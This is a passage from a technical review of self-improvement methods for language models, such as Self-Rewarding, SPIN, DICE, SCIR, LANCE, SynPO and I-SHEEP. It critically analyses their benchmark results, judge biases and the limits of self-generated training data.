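The main measure was AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage that longer answers have with the judge. It rose from 25.5% after the initial SFT to 39.4% after four rounds, compared with 35.5% for Self-Rewarding with the same length control. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder and mostly technical requests, the final score was 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for Self-Rewarding. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the advantage there is uncertain.

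There is less evidence that the judge itself improved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with GPT-4's labels on 56.0% of 170 answer pairs before this training and 57.4% after the fourth round. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

Bias in the meta-judge is a likely reason. It chose the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose whichever came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Training on these verdicts raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used answer pairs alone after that.

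### Judging one reasoning step at a time

A long mathematical solution is hard to grade with a single score, and the score doesn't show where a mistake is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o judge mathematical reasoning. Its scores for complete solutions agreed with human evaluation 32% of the time, while its choices between two possible next steps agreed 88% of the time. Some of that difference is expected because a choice between two options is easier to get right by chance.

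Their method therefore builds its pairs from individual steps:

1. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution.
2. It compares the candidates two at a time, with the problem and the earlier steps in the prompt. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins.
3. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest the rejected step. If all six tie, the program discards the previous step and tries again from there.
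4. The solution continues from the chosen step until it is complete.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs of steps, each with the same problem and the same earlier steps as context.

In the library problem, for example, a pair might begin after the step 140 − 48 = 92. The chosen step would be 92 + 15 = 107 and the rejected step would be 92 − 15 = 77, so the training signal applies directly to the mistake.

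The researchers tested this on two of Alibaba's language models for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics tests before and after three rounds.

| Judging method | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| complete answers | 51.9% → 53.1% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| single steps | 51.3% → 55.7% | 55.9% → 60.6% |

Judging steps gave a higher average at both model sizes, but the average gives a lot of weight to two very small tests. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from three more correct answers on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and five more on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC. On the much larger MATH test, the 72B model improved by one point. The 7B model's gain on MATH, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is stronger evidence that judging steps helps.

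The model was also already a good judge when the loop began. OpenAI's o1 wrote the judging examples for the initial SFT, and the researchers filtered them with a separate reward model. This SFT raised the 7B model's accuracy in judging steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds it was 92.2%. The rounds improved the solutions using a judging ability that came largely from stronger models, but did not improve that ability.

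### Preferring an answer because of how it arose

A loop can do without a judge if it has reason to expect one answer to be better. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which reuses the instructions and answers from a model's SFT. The method assumes that people wrote these answers and that they are better than the model's own. In each round:

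1. The current model answers the instructions in the SFT dataset.
2. Each answer from the dataset becomes the chosen one, and the model's answer to the same instruction the rejected one.
3. Training on the pairs makes the dataset's answers more likely relative to the model's. The updated model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

One of the instructions asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's answer says that it lacks current data but that buses have historically been most popular. The model's answer states, without a source, that 55% of commuters drive and 23% use public transport. Training on this pair discourages such confident, unsourced statistics.

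Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which the new model learns to tell its predecessor's answers from human ones. The game ends when the two are indistinguishable. The loss has the same form as DPO, with the model from the previous round as the reference. At the start of a round the model equals its reference, and the gradient for a dataset answer $y$ and a model answer $y'$ is

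$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\Big)$$

If the model produces each answer as often as it appears in the dataset, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution. The two terms then cancel on average, and the model stops changing. The researchers prove that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the two distributions match.

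SPIN therefore can't be expected to make a model better than the human answers in its dataset. If the model's answer is better than the human one, the label is wrong, and training pushes the model towards the worse answer. Yuan and colleagues make the same criticism and add that SPIN needs a human answer for every instruction, whereas their own method can use new instructions.

Within that limit, SPIN produced large gains, raising the average score of Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 58.14 to 63.16 on a leaderboard of standard tests that included GSM8K. Further SFT on the same dataset either failed to improve the scores or lowered them. ChatGPT generated the conversations in that dataset, UltraChat, so the experiment mostly shows a small model moving closer to a stronger one rather than to people.

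A gap in style between the dataset's answers and the model's own can also make SPIN's pairs less useful. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *SGPO*, argue that a model learns more easily from an answer that is slightly better than its own and that it could plausibly have written. Their method works in two stages:

1. The model answers a small set of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites each answer with the dataset's answer as a guide, and the researchers train the model to produce such improved versions. They leave the dataset's answer out of the model's prompt at this stage so that it doesn't learn to copy.
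2. The model answers the instructions in a larger set and then improves its own answers, this time with the dataset's answers in the prompt. DPO trains it on the improved version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

With Qwen2.5-7B, SGPO scored up to 16.0 points higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and up to 17.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. With Llama-3-8B, the largest gains were 6.3 and 13.9 points. The model generates both answers in every pair used for DPO, but it learned what an improvement looks like from GPT-4 Turbo. The procedure also doesn't check individual pairs, so if a rewrite introduces a factual error into a correct answer, the faulty version still becomes the chosen one. A related approach instead constructs the rejected answer by deliberately adding flaws.

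### Using the implicit reward as a judge

A model trained with DPO can be used to score answers. In the DPO derivation, the part of the reward that differs between two answers to the same instruction is $\beta\,\Delta(y)$. This part is called the implicit reward, and it measures how much more likely the answer became during training. In the library example, $\Delta$ was 3 for the 107 solution and −5 for the 77 solution, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 their implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.5. A program can calculate the same score for answers outside the training data.

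Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, turned this into a loop called DICE. Their starting models had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preferences from GPT-4. A round proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each instruction.
2. A program computes the implicit reward of each answer and subtracts a penalty proportional to its length.
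3. The answer with the highest result becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest the rejected one.
4. The researchers mix these pairs with some from UltraFeedback, so that the model doesn't drift too far from the original preferences, and run DPO again.

The program sets the length penalty so that chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. Without the penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

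After two rounds of DICE, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B-beta and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a version of Llama-3-8B. When the researchers instead prompted the models to grade their own answers, the win rates were 14.1% and 21.8%. But much of DICE's advantage came from the length penalty. Without the penalty or the UltraFeedback pairs, Zephyr reached only 13.3% after one round, compared with 15.4% with prompted grading. Adding only the penalty raised DICE's result to 18.9%.

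There is some direct evidence that the labels were good. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preferences and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. Chen, Liu and colleagues think that the implicit reward does better on the model's own answers, while reward models trained on enough data do better over a wider range of tasks. They did not see further improvement after three rounds.

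The implicit reward depends on the earlier DPO training, so if that training went badly, it can ruin the whole loop. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses an even simpler score in its theoretical analysis, the log-probability of the answer under the current model. This score needs no earlier preference training, but it favours answers the model was already likely to write.

### Judges that favour length, formatting and tone

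A judge can prefer an answer for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that model judges sometimes invent criteria and tend to favour models similar to themselves. This favouritism should matter less in a self-judging loop, because the same model wrote both answers. But a preference for long or confident answers affects the labels directly.

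Yu and colleagues measured three such biases using 150 items, 50 for each bias. In each item, a judge must pick the better answer even though length, formatting or a confident, professional tone may favour the worse one. They tested nine models with and without a rubric (written criteria for a good answer). The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Misleading feature | Without rubric | With rubric |
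|---|---|---|
| length | 48% | 75% |
| formatting | 42% | 70% |
| tone | 51% | 78% |

Without a rubric, the best model, GPT-5.1, averaged only 54% accuracy over the three biases, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 28% of the formatting items. Rubrics raised the accuracy of every model on every bias. With rubrics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best, at 84%, while two models trained as judges reached only 65%.

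The researchers selected items that exploit known weaknesses, so these figures don't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs. With 50 items per bias, a single model's score is also uncertain by up to 14 points either way. The consistent direction of the improvement is more convincing than any one score.

A judge with accuracy below 50% is worse for a training loop than random labels. Random labels mostly cancel out, but a judge that is right on 42% of such pairs trains the model, on balance, towards the worse answers. The model then writes more answers with the misleading feature, so the judge can repeat its mistake more often in the next round.

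Rubrics reduce this risk but don't remove it. Self-Rewarding used the same rubric to grade answers to every instruction. The rubric reserved a fifth point for answers without extraneous information, but the answers still more than doubled in length. More specific criteria might work better, but someone has to write them, and if the model in training writes them, they may contain the same biases as its grades.

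### Two judges inside one model

After a round of DPO, a self-rewarding model can label a preference pair using either a grading prompt or its implicit reward. If both methods measured quality well, they would usually agree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared them by running the Self-Rewarding procedure on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The two methods disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

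Two coin tosses would also disagree half of the time, and the prompted judge was close to a coin toss, with an accuracy of about 50% on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known labels. This explains why three rounds of Self-Rewarding left Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate almost unchanged, at 10.7%. Yuan and colleagues had used a model ten times larger, with a much better judge.

Most of the apparent gain for a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, came from longer answers. Its ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

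The researchers' remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), makes the two judges agree more often and trains only on pairs where they do:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 4,000 instructions, and a program picks two of them at random as an unlabelled pair.
2. At each training step, both judges estimate the probability that one answer is better. The prompted judge's estimate is an average over two wordings and both orders of the answers.
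3. If one judge is at least 70% confident, a consistency loss pulls the other judge's estimate towards it. For instance, if the implicit reward gives 80% and the prompted judge 55%, training moves the 55% towards 80%.
4. If both judges prefer the same answer, DPO also trains the model on the pair.

The total loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbf{1}[\text{judges agree}]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

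where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the judges agree and 0 otherwise. Because the labels are computed during training, they reflect the latest version of the model instead of the one that began the round. In later rounds, the researchers also added a penalty for length.

Three rounds raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 22.1% to 35.0%. The last round took Mistral-7B from 18.5% to 24.9%, but only to 22.7% without the consistency loss and 22.4% when it trained on pairs regardless of agreement. The consistency loss and the use of agreement both contribute, but neither accounts for most of that round's gain.

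Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, because both judges depend on the same weights and training that rewards agreement could make them share a mistake. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against such shared mistakes. On RewardBench, labels on which the judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone, and with Mistral-7B-Instruct the accuracy of the agreed labels increased from round to round. But SCIR did not improve mathematics or general knowledge. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 36.6% before SCIR and 36.5% after.

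### Own answers, outside preferences

Some training recipes combine a model's own answers with preference judgements from another source. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues had Mistral-7B write the answers and a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, choose between them. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 15.9%, compared with 10.7% when Mistral-7B did the judging. Mistral-7B wrote the answers in both cases, which suggests that the better labels explain the difference.

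Readers can't tell from the name of a training algorithm whether the preference judgements came from the model itself or from an outside source. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, names DPO and GRPO as the methods of preference alignment, and either can use both kinds of judgement. Suppose such a model answers its own training prompts and an outside frontier model picks the better answer. The data are then on-policy, and the rejected answers contain the model's real mistakes. But the preference is distilled from the frontier model, so a gain would not show that the trained model could have recognised the better answers itself.

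SGPO is closer to self-labelling, because it uses GPT-4 Turbo only once, before the model starts to produce its own pairs. The frontier-model recipe uses outside judgement for every pair, so it can keep correcting the model as the model's answers change, but it continues to depend on a stronger system.

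## Loops that generate both instructions and preferences

Self-Rewarding trained a model on preference pairs that the model itself had labelled, but a separate, fixed model wrote the new instructions. Some later methods give both jobs to the model being trained. One is LANCE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language Models as Continuous Self-Evolving Data Engineers*. Each round produces new instructions for SFT and new pairs for DPO. LANCE's largest gains were in mathematics, although it started from general conversations.

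### How LANCE builds its data

The seed data consist of 8,816 examples. Of these, 3,184 are ChatGPT's conversations from UltraChat, which show the model how to answer. The other 5,632 are from Open Assistant and teach it to judge. Llama3-70B, a model ten times the size of the one in training, wrote a score and a rationale for each of these, and the researchers kept only the ones that were consistent with human scores. SFT on the mixture produces the starting model. Each round then has six steps:

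1. The model scores the examples in the seed pool from 0 to 10 for qualities such as clarity, usefulness and safety. It scores each example four times, and a program averages the results.
2. If an example's average is below 7, the model writes four new instructions on the same theme and answers them.
3. If the average is 7 or higher, the model writes four deliberately flawed answers to the existing instruction.
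4. A filter removes very short and very long texts, as well as those that ROUGE-L finds too similar to existing ones.
5. The model scores the new data. New instructions and answers that score at least 7 join the SFT data. When two answers share an instruction, the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer and the other the rejected one.
6. SFT trains the model on all the instruction data so far, and DPO then trains it on all the pairs. The new examples also join the seed pool for the next round.

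One seed example combined a recipe for rice with asparagus and an abrupt question about a particular white wine. The model replaced it with a request for a wine to go with a Thai green curry. Another seed example, which scored well, explained how to wrap a present professionally. The model's flawed version advised guessing how much paper to use and trimming the ribbon with one's teeth.

The present-wrapping pair has a reliable label, but it probably teaches the model little, because the model would rarely write the rejected answer when asked for a good one. A pair in which both answers were meant to be good would better reflect the model's real mistakes. The scores in step 1 also measure the quality of each example rather than how well the model handles the topic. LANCE therefore adds instructions where the seed data are poor, unlike KITE, which targets the model's weak areas.

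Wang, Wang and colleagues write that LANCE needs no human or external model to construct its data. That is true of the rounds, but the model had first learned to judge from Llama3-70B's rationales and human scores, and to answer partly from ChatGPT. The same judge then sorts the seeds, filters the instructions and labels the pairs.

### Results and baselines

The main experiment used Qwen2-7B, a pre-trained model from Alibaba. After four rounds, its average score on six tests rose from 64.60 to 68.24. The tests were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and HellaSwag and Winogrande (everyday reasoning). Almost all of the gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 60.96 to 82.11. The average of the other five went from 65.3 to 65.5.

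The researchers also ran Self-Instruct, SPIN and I-SHEEP (a loop that uses only SFT) on the same model. The table also includes their results on MATH, which is not one of the six tests.

| Qwen2-7B after | Six-test average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the seed data | 64.60 | 60.96 | 41.74 |
| Self-Instruct, 50,000 examples | 64.66 | 65.20 | 11.98 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 68.00 | 81.43 | 25.62 |
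| SPIN, round 4 | 66.96 | 80.74 | 17.80 |
| I-SHEEP, round 4 | 67.06 | 78.54 | 34.40 |
| LANCE, round 4 | 68.24 | 82.11 | 48.12 |

None of these loops started from GSM8K, yet every one raised the GSM8K score, and all except LANCE lowered the MATH score.

Part of the fall on MATH may be due to format. The researchers included no worked examples in the prompt for MATH, but four in the prompt for Minerva Math, another test of advanced problems. On Minerva Math, the Self-Instruct model scored 44.68, the same as the SFT model, and SPIN's models scored slightly higher. These models could evidently still solve hard problems when the prompt included examples of how to set out a solution. I-SHEEP's scores fell on both tests, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

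But users rarely supply four worked examples, so the failures without them still matter. These failures also extended to other languages. On MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K problems, SPIN's average over German, French, Spanish and Swahili fell from 43.1 to 17.6 by round four, and its French score from 58.0 to 4.0. Its score on the English problems stayed above 80 throughout. LANCE, which also trained only on English text, raised the average to 53.1.

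### How much of the gain is recovery

The comparison starts from Qwen2-7B after SFT on the seed data, and the researchers do not report how the model performed before SFT. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports scores of 79.9 on GSM8K and 44.2 on MATH for the untuned model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 80.2 and 43.5 for the same model.

The initial SFT therefore seems to have lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 19 points. LANCE then raised it by 21, to about two points above the untuned model's score. By this estimate, about nine-tenths of LANCE's gain on GSM8K recovered what the SFT had lost. On MATH, the final score is about four points above the untuned model's, so more than half of LANCE's gain there appears to be new.

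These comparisons are rough because the test conditions differed. Alibaba used five worked examples for GSM8K and four for MATH, whereas the LANCE experiments used four for GSM8K and none for MATH. Worked examples usually help a pre-trained model, so LANCE's real advantage on MATH may be larger than four points.

The baselines also suggest recovery on GSM8K. SPIN, I-SHEEP and LANCE train on very different data, but all three finished within about two points of the untuned model's score. SPIN did so in one round, using only the existing seed instructions, which probably didn't teach the model much arithmetic. It seems much more likely that the model still had the ability and the first SFT had made it harder to elicit.

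Wang, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that writing and reviewing data forces the model to reason in several steps, and the model then learns this habit from the resulting data. This could account for some of the improvement on MATH, where only LANCE improved, but it can't explain why SPIN, which has no such steps, did almost as well on GSM8K.

A second experiment began with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. LANCE raised its six-test average from 67.48 to 69.22, with gains on every test except Winogrande. The largest gains were on GSM8K (79.83 to 83.55) and ARC-Challenge (53.07 to 55.89). This is better evidence of broad improvement than the first experiment, but the gain is small, and the average fell in the second round before rising again. I-SHEEP reached 68.67 after a single round. The starting scores were again measured after SFT on the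 seed data, so some of LANCE's gain may also be recovery from that training.

### What SFT and DPO each contribute

The researchers ran LANCE with Qwen2-7B once without DPO and once without the SFT step in each round, to separate the effects of the two training steps. The table shows the six-test averages.

| Round | Full LANCE | Without DPO | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 64.60 | 64.60 | 64.60 |
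| 1 | 65.58 | 66.89 | 61.57 |
| 2 | 65.65 | 67.08 | 61.00 |
| 3 | 67.92 | 67.85 | 59.23 |
| 4 | 68.24 | 67.79 | 64.08 |

The 2024 version of this table gave a starting average of 61.42, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The individual scores average 64.60, and the version published in 2025 corrects the figure. The error made DPO alone appear to improve the model by more than two points over four rounds, when it actually left the model below its starting average in every round.

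GSM8K again accounts for the pattern. Without SFT, the GSM8K score fell to 26.46 in round three, less than half its starting value, while the average of the other five tests rose slightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT matters more because only the SFT data contain new instructions. The preference pairs reuse instructions already in the pool.

The researchers also conclude that DPO speeds up progress and sustains it. The claim about speed doesn't fit their results, since the version without DPO was ahead for two rounds and practically level in the third. The version with DPO fell behind because DPO lowered the scores reached after SFT. In round one, SFT brought Qwen2-7B to 75.74 on GSM8K and DPO then lowered it to 67.32. In round two, DPO lowered the score from 81.35 to 66.64. It did little harm in round three and none in round four. (The table of scores after each step evidently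 swaps the individual results of the two Qwen2 models, because the averages only fit when they are switched back.)

The version with DPO finished less than half a point ahead, and each version was run only once. The researchers believe the extra step makes the model better at generating data for later rounds. It might help indirectly in this way, but such a small difference is weak evidence that it does.

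The cut-off of 7 is similarly hard to assess. Changing it in only the fourth round gave a final average of 67.81 with a cut-off of 6 and 67.60 with 8, compared with 68.24 with 7. GSM8K again accounted for most of those differences.

In a more useful test, the researchers compared the self-written instructions with extra conversations from UltraChat. LANCE's SFT data grew from 8,816 to 37,660 examples, and Qwen2-7B did better with it than with equal amounts of UltraChat data, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. But SFT on a mixture that included UltraChat had already lowered the GSM8K score, and more UltraChat data may have kept it low.

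LANCE's gains with other models were modest. Two rounds raised Zephyr-7B's average score from 56.52 to 57.43, and about four-fifths of that increase came from GSM8K. One round raised Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct's average from 68.26 to 68.63, while its GSM8K score fell slightly. The same researchers ran these experiments, so the results aren't an independent replication.

### SynPO: prompts from keywords, pairs from rewriting

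LANCE obtains its rejected answers by making good ones worse. SynPO, described in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), instead improves the model's answers. It starts from 18,000 UltraFeedback instructions with answers by GPT-4 Turbo.

The first step is to train a copy of the model to write instructions from keywords. Each training example contains two keywords from a seed instruction and one from an unrelated instruction, so that the model learns to ignore keywords that don't fit. The trained model then writes each new instruction from three keywords in a random paragraph of web text. Given "harbour", "permit" and "winter", it might write a request for advice about mooring a boat. Because the model learns the form of an instruction from the seeds but gets its topics from web text, it imitates the seeds less than it would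 if it were shown complete examples.

Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The current model answers the seed instructions. The researchers train a copy of the initial model to turn these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the "response improver".
2. The current model answers 50,000 new instructions, and the improver rewrites the answers. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen one.
3. The initial model's answer to the same instruction becomes the rejected one.
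4. A scoring model compares the two, and the researchers keep only the pairs with a large gap in favour of the chosen answer.
5. Preference training starts again from the initial model, using the pairs from all rounds so far. The loss is SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

Because the rejected answers always come from the initial model, the gap between chosen and rejected answers can grow as the current model improves. Restarting from the initial model also makes the rejected answers on-policy when training begins.

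The researchers compared SynPO with Self-Rewarding on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, after SFT of both models on UltraChat. Self-Rewarding had the same 18,000 seeds as SynPO, plus 16,000 judging examples from GPT-4 Turbo. Both methods used SimPO. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | Mistral, SynPO | Mistral, Self-Rewarding | Llama, SynPO | Llama, Self-Rewarding |
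|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 10.6% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 22.4% | 23.4% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 26.1% | 32.1% | 24.8% |

Self-Rewarding was well ahead after one round, but SynPO overtook it in the second and finished seven to eight points higher. On Arena-Hard, SynPO's results peaked in the third round. Its final lead there was 6.4 points with Llama-3-8B and 1.7 with Mistral-7B.

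The seed data alone produced over 70% of SynPO's total gain. When Dong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on GPT-4 Turbo's 18,000 answers and then on pairs comparing those answers with the model's own, its win rate reached 24.6%, about the same as after four rounds of Self-Rewarding. The self-generated data, which included new instructions, added the remaining 7.5 points. Repeating the seed pairs didn't help, as a second pass lowered the win rate to 22.4%.

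The keyword method itself made only a small difference. With 20,000 instructions from each source and SynPO's way of building pairs, the length-controlled win rate was 24.3% for keyword instructions, 23.8% for UltraFeedback's and 21.7% for Self-Instruct's. Without the length control, UltraFeedback's instructions scored slightly higher than the keyword ones.

SynPO raised the average score on the same six non-conversational tests from 58.20 to 61.39 for Mistral-7B and from 63.34 to 68.34 for Llama-3-8B. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, where Mistral-7B improved by 16 points and Llama-3-8B by 18. UltraFeedback takes some of its instructions from TruthfulQA, so the seeds may have included test questions along with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them.

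Mistral-7B's GSM8K score fell from 34.72 to a low of 25.26 in round three and ended at 31.08, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 51.93 to 55.72. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring models. A filter with only 0.4 billion parameters scored Mistral's pairs, while ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3, scored Llama's and probably caught more wrong solutions. Alibaba's two reports list GSM8K scores of 56.0 and 55.3 for the untuned Llama-3-8B, so SynPO brought that model back to about where it had been before SFT on UltraChat.

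### I-SHEEP: the same idea with SFT only

*I-SHEEP* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has pre-trained models write instructions, as in Self-Instruct, then answer them and score the results, without using preference pairs. In the main setting, each round generates 10,000 examples, discards those scoring below 8, and retrains the original pre-trained model on the rest. Starting afresh each round worked better than continuing from the previous round's model or pooling the data from all rounds.

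The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen-1.5 and measured progress with IFEval, a set of instructions chosen so that a program can check whether a model followed them. Models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters stopped improving after two rounds, the 32-billion model after three and the 72-billion model after five. The largest model's accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 44.6% in the fifth, then fell to 42.3%.

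Repeating the loop helped more than generating a larger dataset at once. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% on IFEval after three rounds, compared with 38.1% when trained on 30,000 examples from a single round. Self-scoring also helped, since the model scored only 37.5% after three rounds without it.

Liang and colleagues reported scores for the untuned models on the standard tests. These scores show losses that a comparison between rounds would miss. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 51.0 before tuning to 45.8, 42.8 and 40.5 in successive rounds. The smallest model lost more than half its score. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 12 points, but it gained slightly more from Self-Instruct data without any self-scoring.

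The 72-billion-parameter model also became much worse at the second turn of a conversation from the fourth round, because all of the generated conversations had a single turn. Its overall score on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, fell from 7.97 to 5.45 out of 10, while its IFEval score was still rising over the same round.

### Later loops

Sun, Zhang and Zeng's *A Dual-Phase Self-Evolution Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework that trains a model for user preferences and domain competence together. An earlier account, *A Novel Self-Evolution Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), criticises iterative preference methods for fitting a model to users' tastes while neglecting its underlying abilities. The researchers report better results than with SFT, preference optimisation or added memory, on both general tests and long conversations.

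Other successors change the verifier. *CoEvolve* (2026) trains a model as an agent that uses software tools, and checks each new task by interacting with the agent's environment. This raised scores on AppWorld and BFCL, two tests of such agents, by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.6 for Qwen3-4B and 18.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These gains are measured against the base models, so they don't raise the same question of recovery as LANCE's GSM8K result.

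*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) observes that self-evolving methods depend on feedback that is easy to obtain, for example by checking an answer or running code. In CoEvolve, the environment provides such feedback for tool use.

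## Why training on its own output can help a model, and where it stops

When a model writes its own training instructions, answers them and judges the answers, all the data come from the model, so it isn't obvious how training on them could help. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, no processing of a model's outputs can add information about the world that the model lacked. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this theorem and argues that such training can only make knowledge the model already has easier to use.

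A model that trains on plain samples of its own answers should in fact learn nothing on average. SFT on an answer $y$ moves the weights along the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y)$. If the model samples $y$ from its own distribution, the average of that gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

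because the probabilities always sum to 1. Each answer pushes up its own probability at the expense of the others, and the pushes cancel.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its unchecked answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The model became more confident, mostly because it trained on each answer twice and partly because the sampler skipped unlikely tokens. When the researchers removed both of these departures from the theory, the model's answers stayed as varied as before, although they ran that version only once. A loop therefore needs some way to separate good answers from bad ones to improve a model.

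### The usual explanation

Most accounts of self-improvement rest on four claims:

1. A model can tell good answers from bad ones better than it can produce good ones.
2. The answers it selects are therefore better, on average, than the answers it samples.
3. Training on the selected answers makes the model produce more answers like them.
4. The updated model is still better at judging than at answering, so another round can bring another gain.

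The claim about judging has some support from computer science, since for many problems checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but filling it in can take a long search. A language model, however, has to learn how to check, and may not have done so.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, combined the claims about judging and selection into a single measurable quantity. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers, $g$ the model that judges them, and $J(f)$ the average quality of $f$'s answers, such as its accuracy on a mathematics test. The judge gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, which a function $w$ turns into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

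$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\;w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big)$$

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement that this brings:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

In a self-judging loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 20 points. If it also accepted 80% of its wrong answers, the accepted answers would still be 60% correct and the gap would be zero.

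The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest gain possible. In the example, the gain is 20 out of a possible 40 points, so the relative gap is 0.5. This measure is fairer to strong models, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

Song and colleagues measured both gaps in pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models and Llama-2 7B could solve some of the problems but had no positive gap with nearly every way of judging. One exception was a 3.4-point gap for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 when it judged answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". When models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training,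 but the absolute gap did not.

The researchers also let one model judge another. The gap widened when the judge was stronger and narrowed when the writer was stronger, because a stronger writer's mistakes were harder to detect. A model that improves at both writing and judging therefore won't necessarily gain more from its own judgements.

### Tasks that a model can't judge

The gap also depends on the task. The table shows Qwen-2's results on trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

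| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

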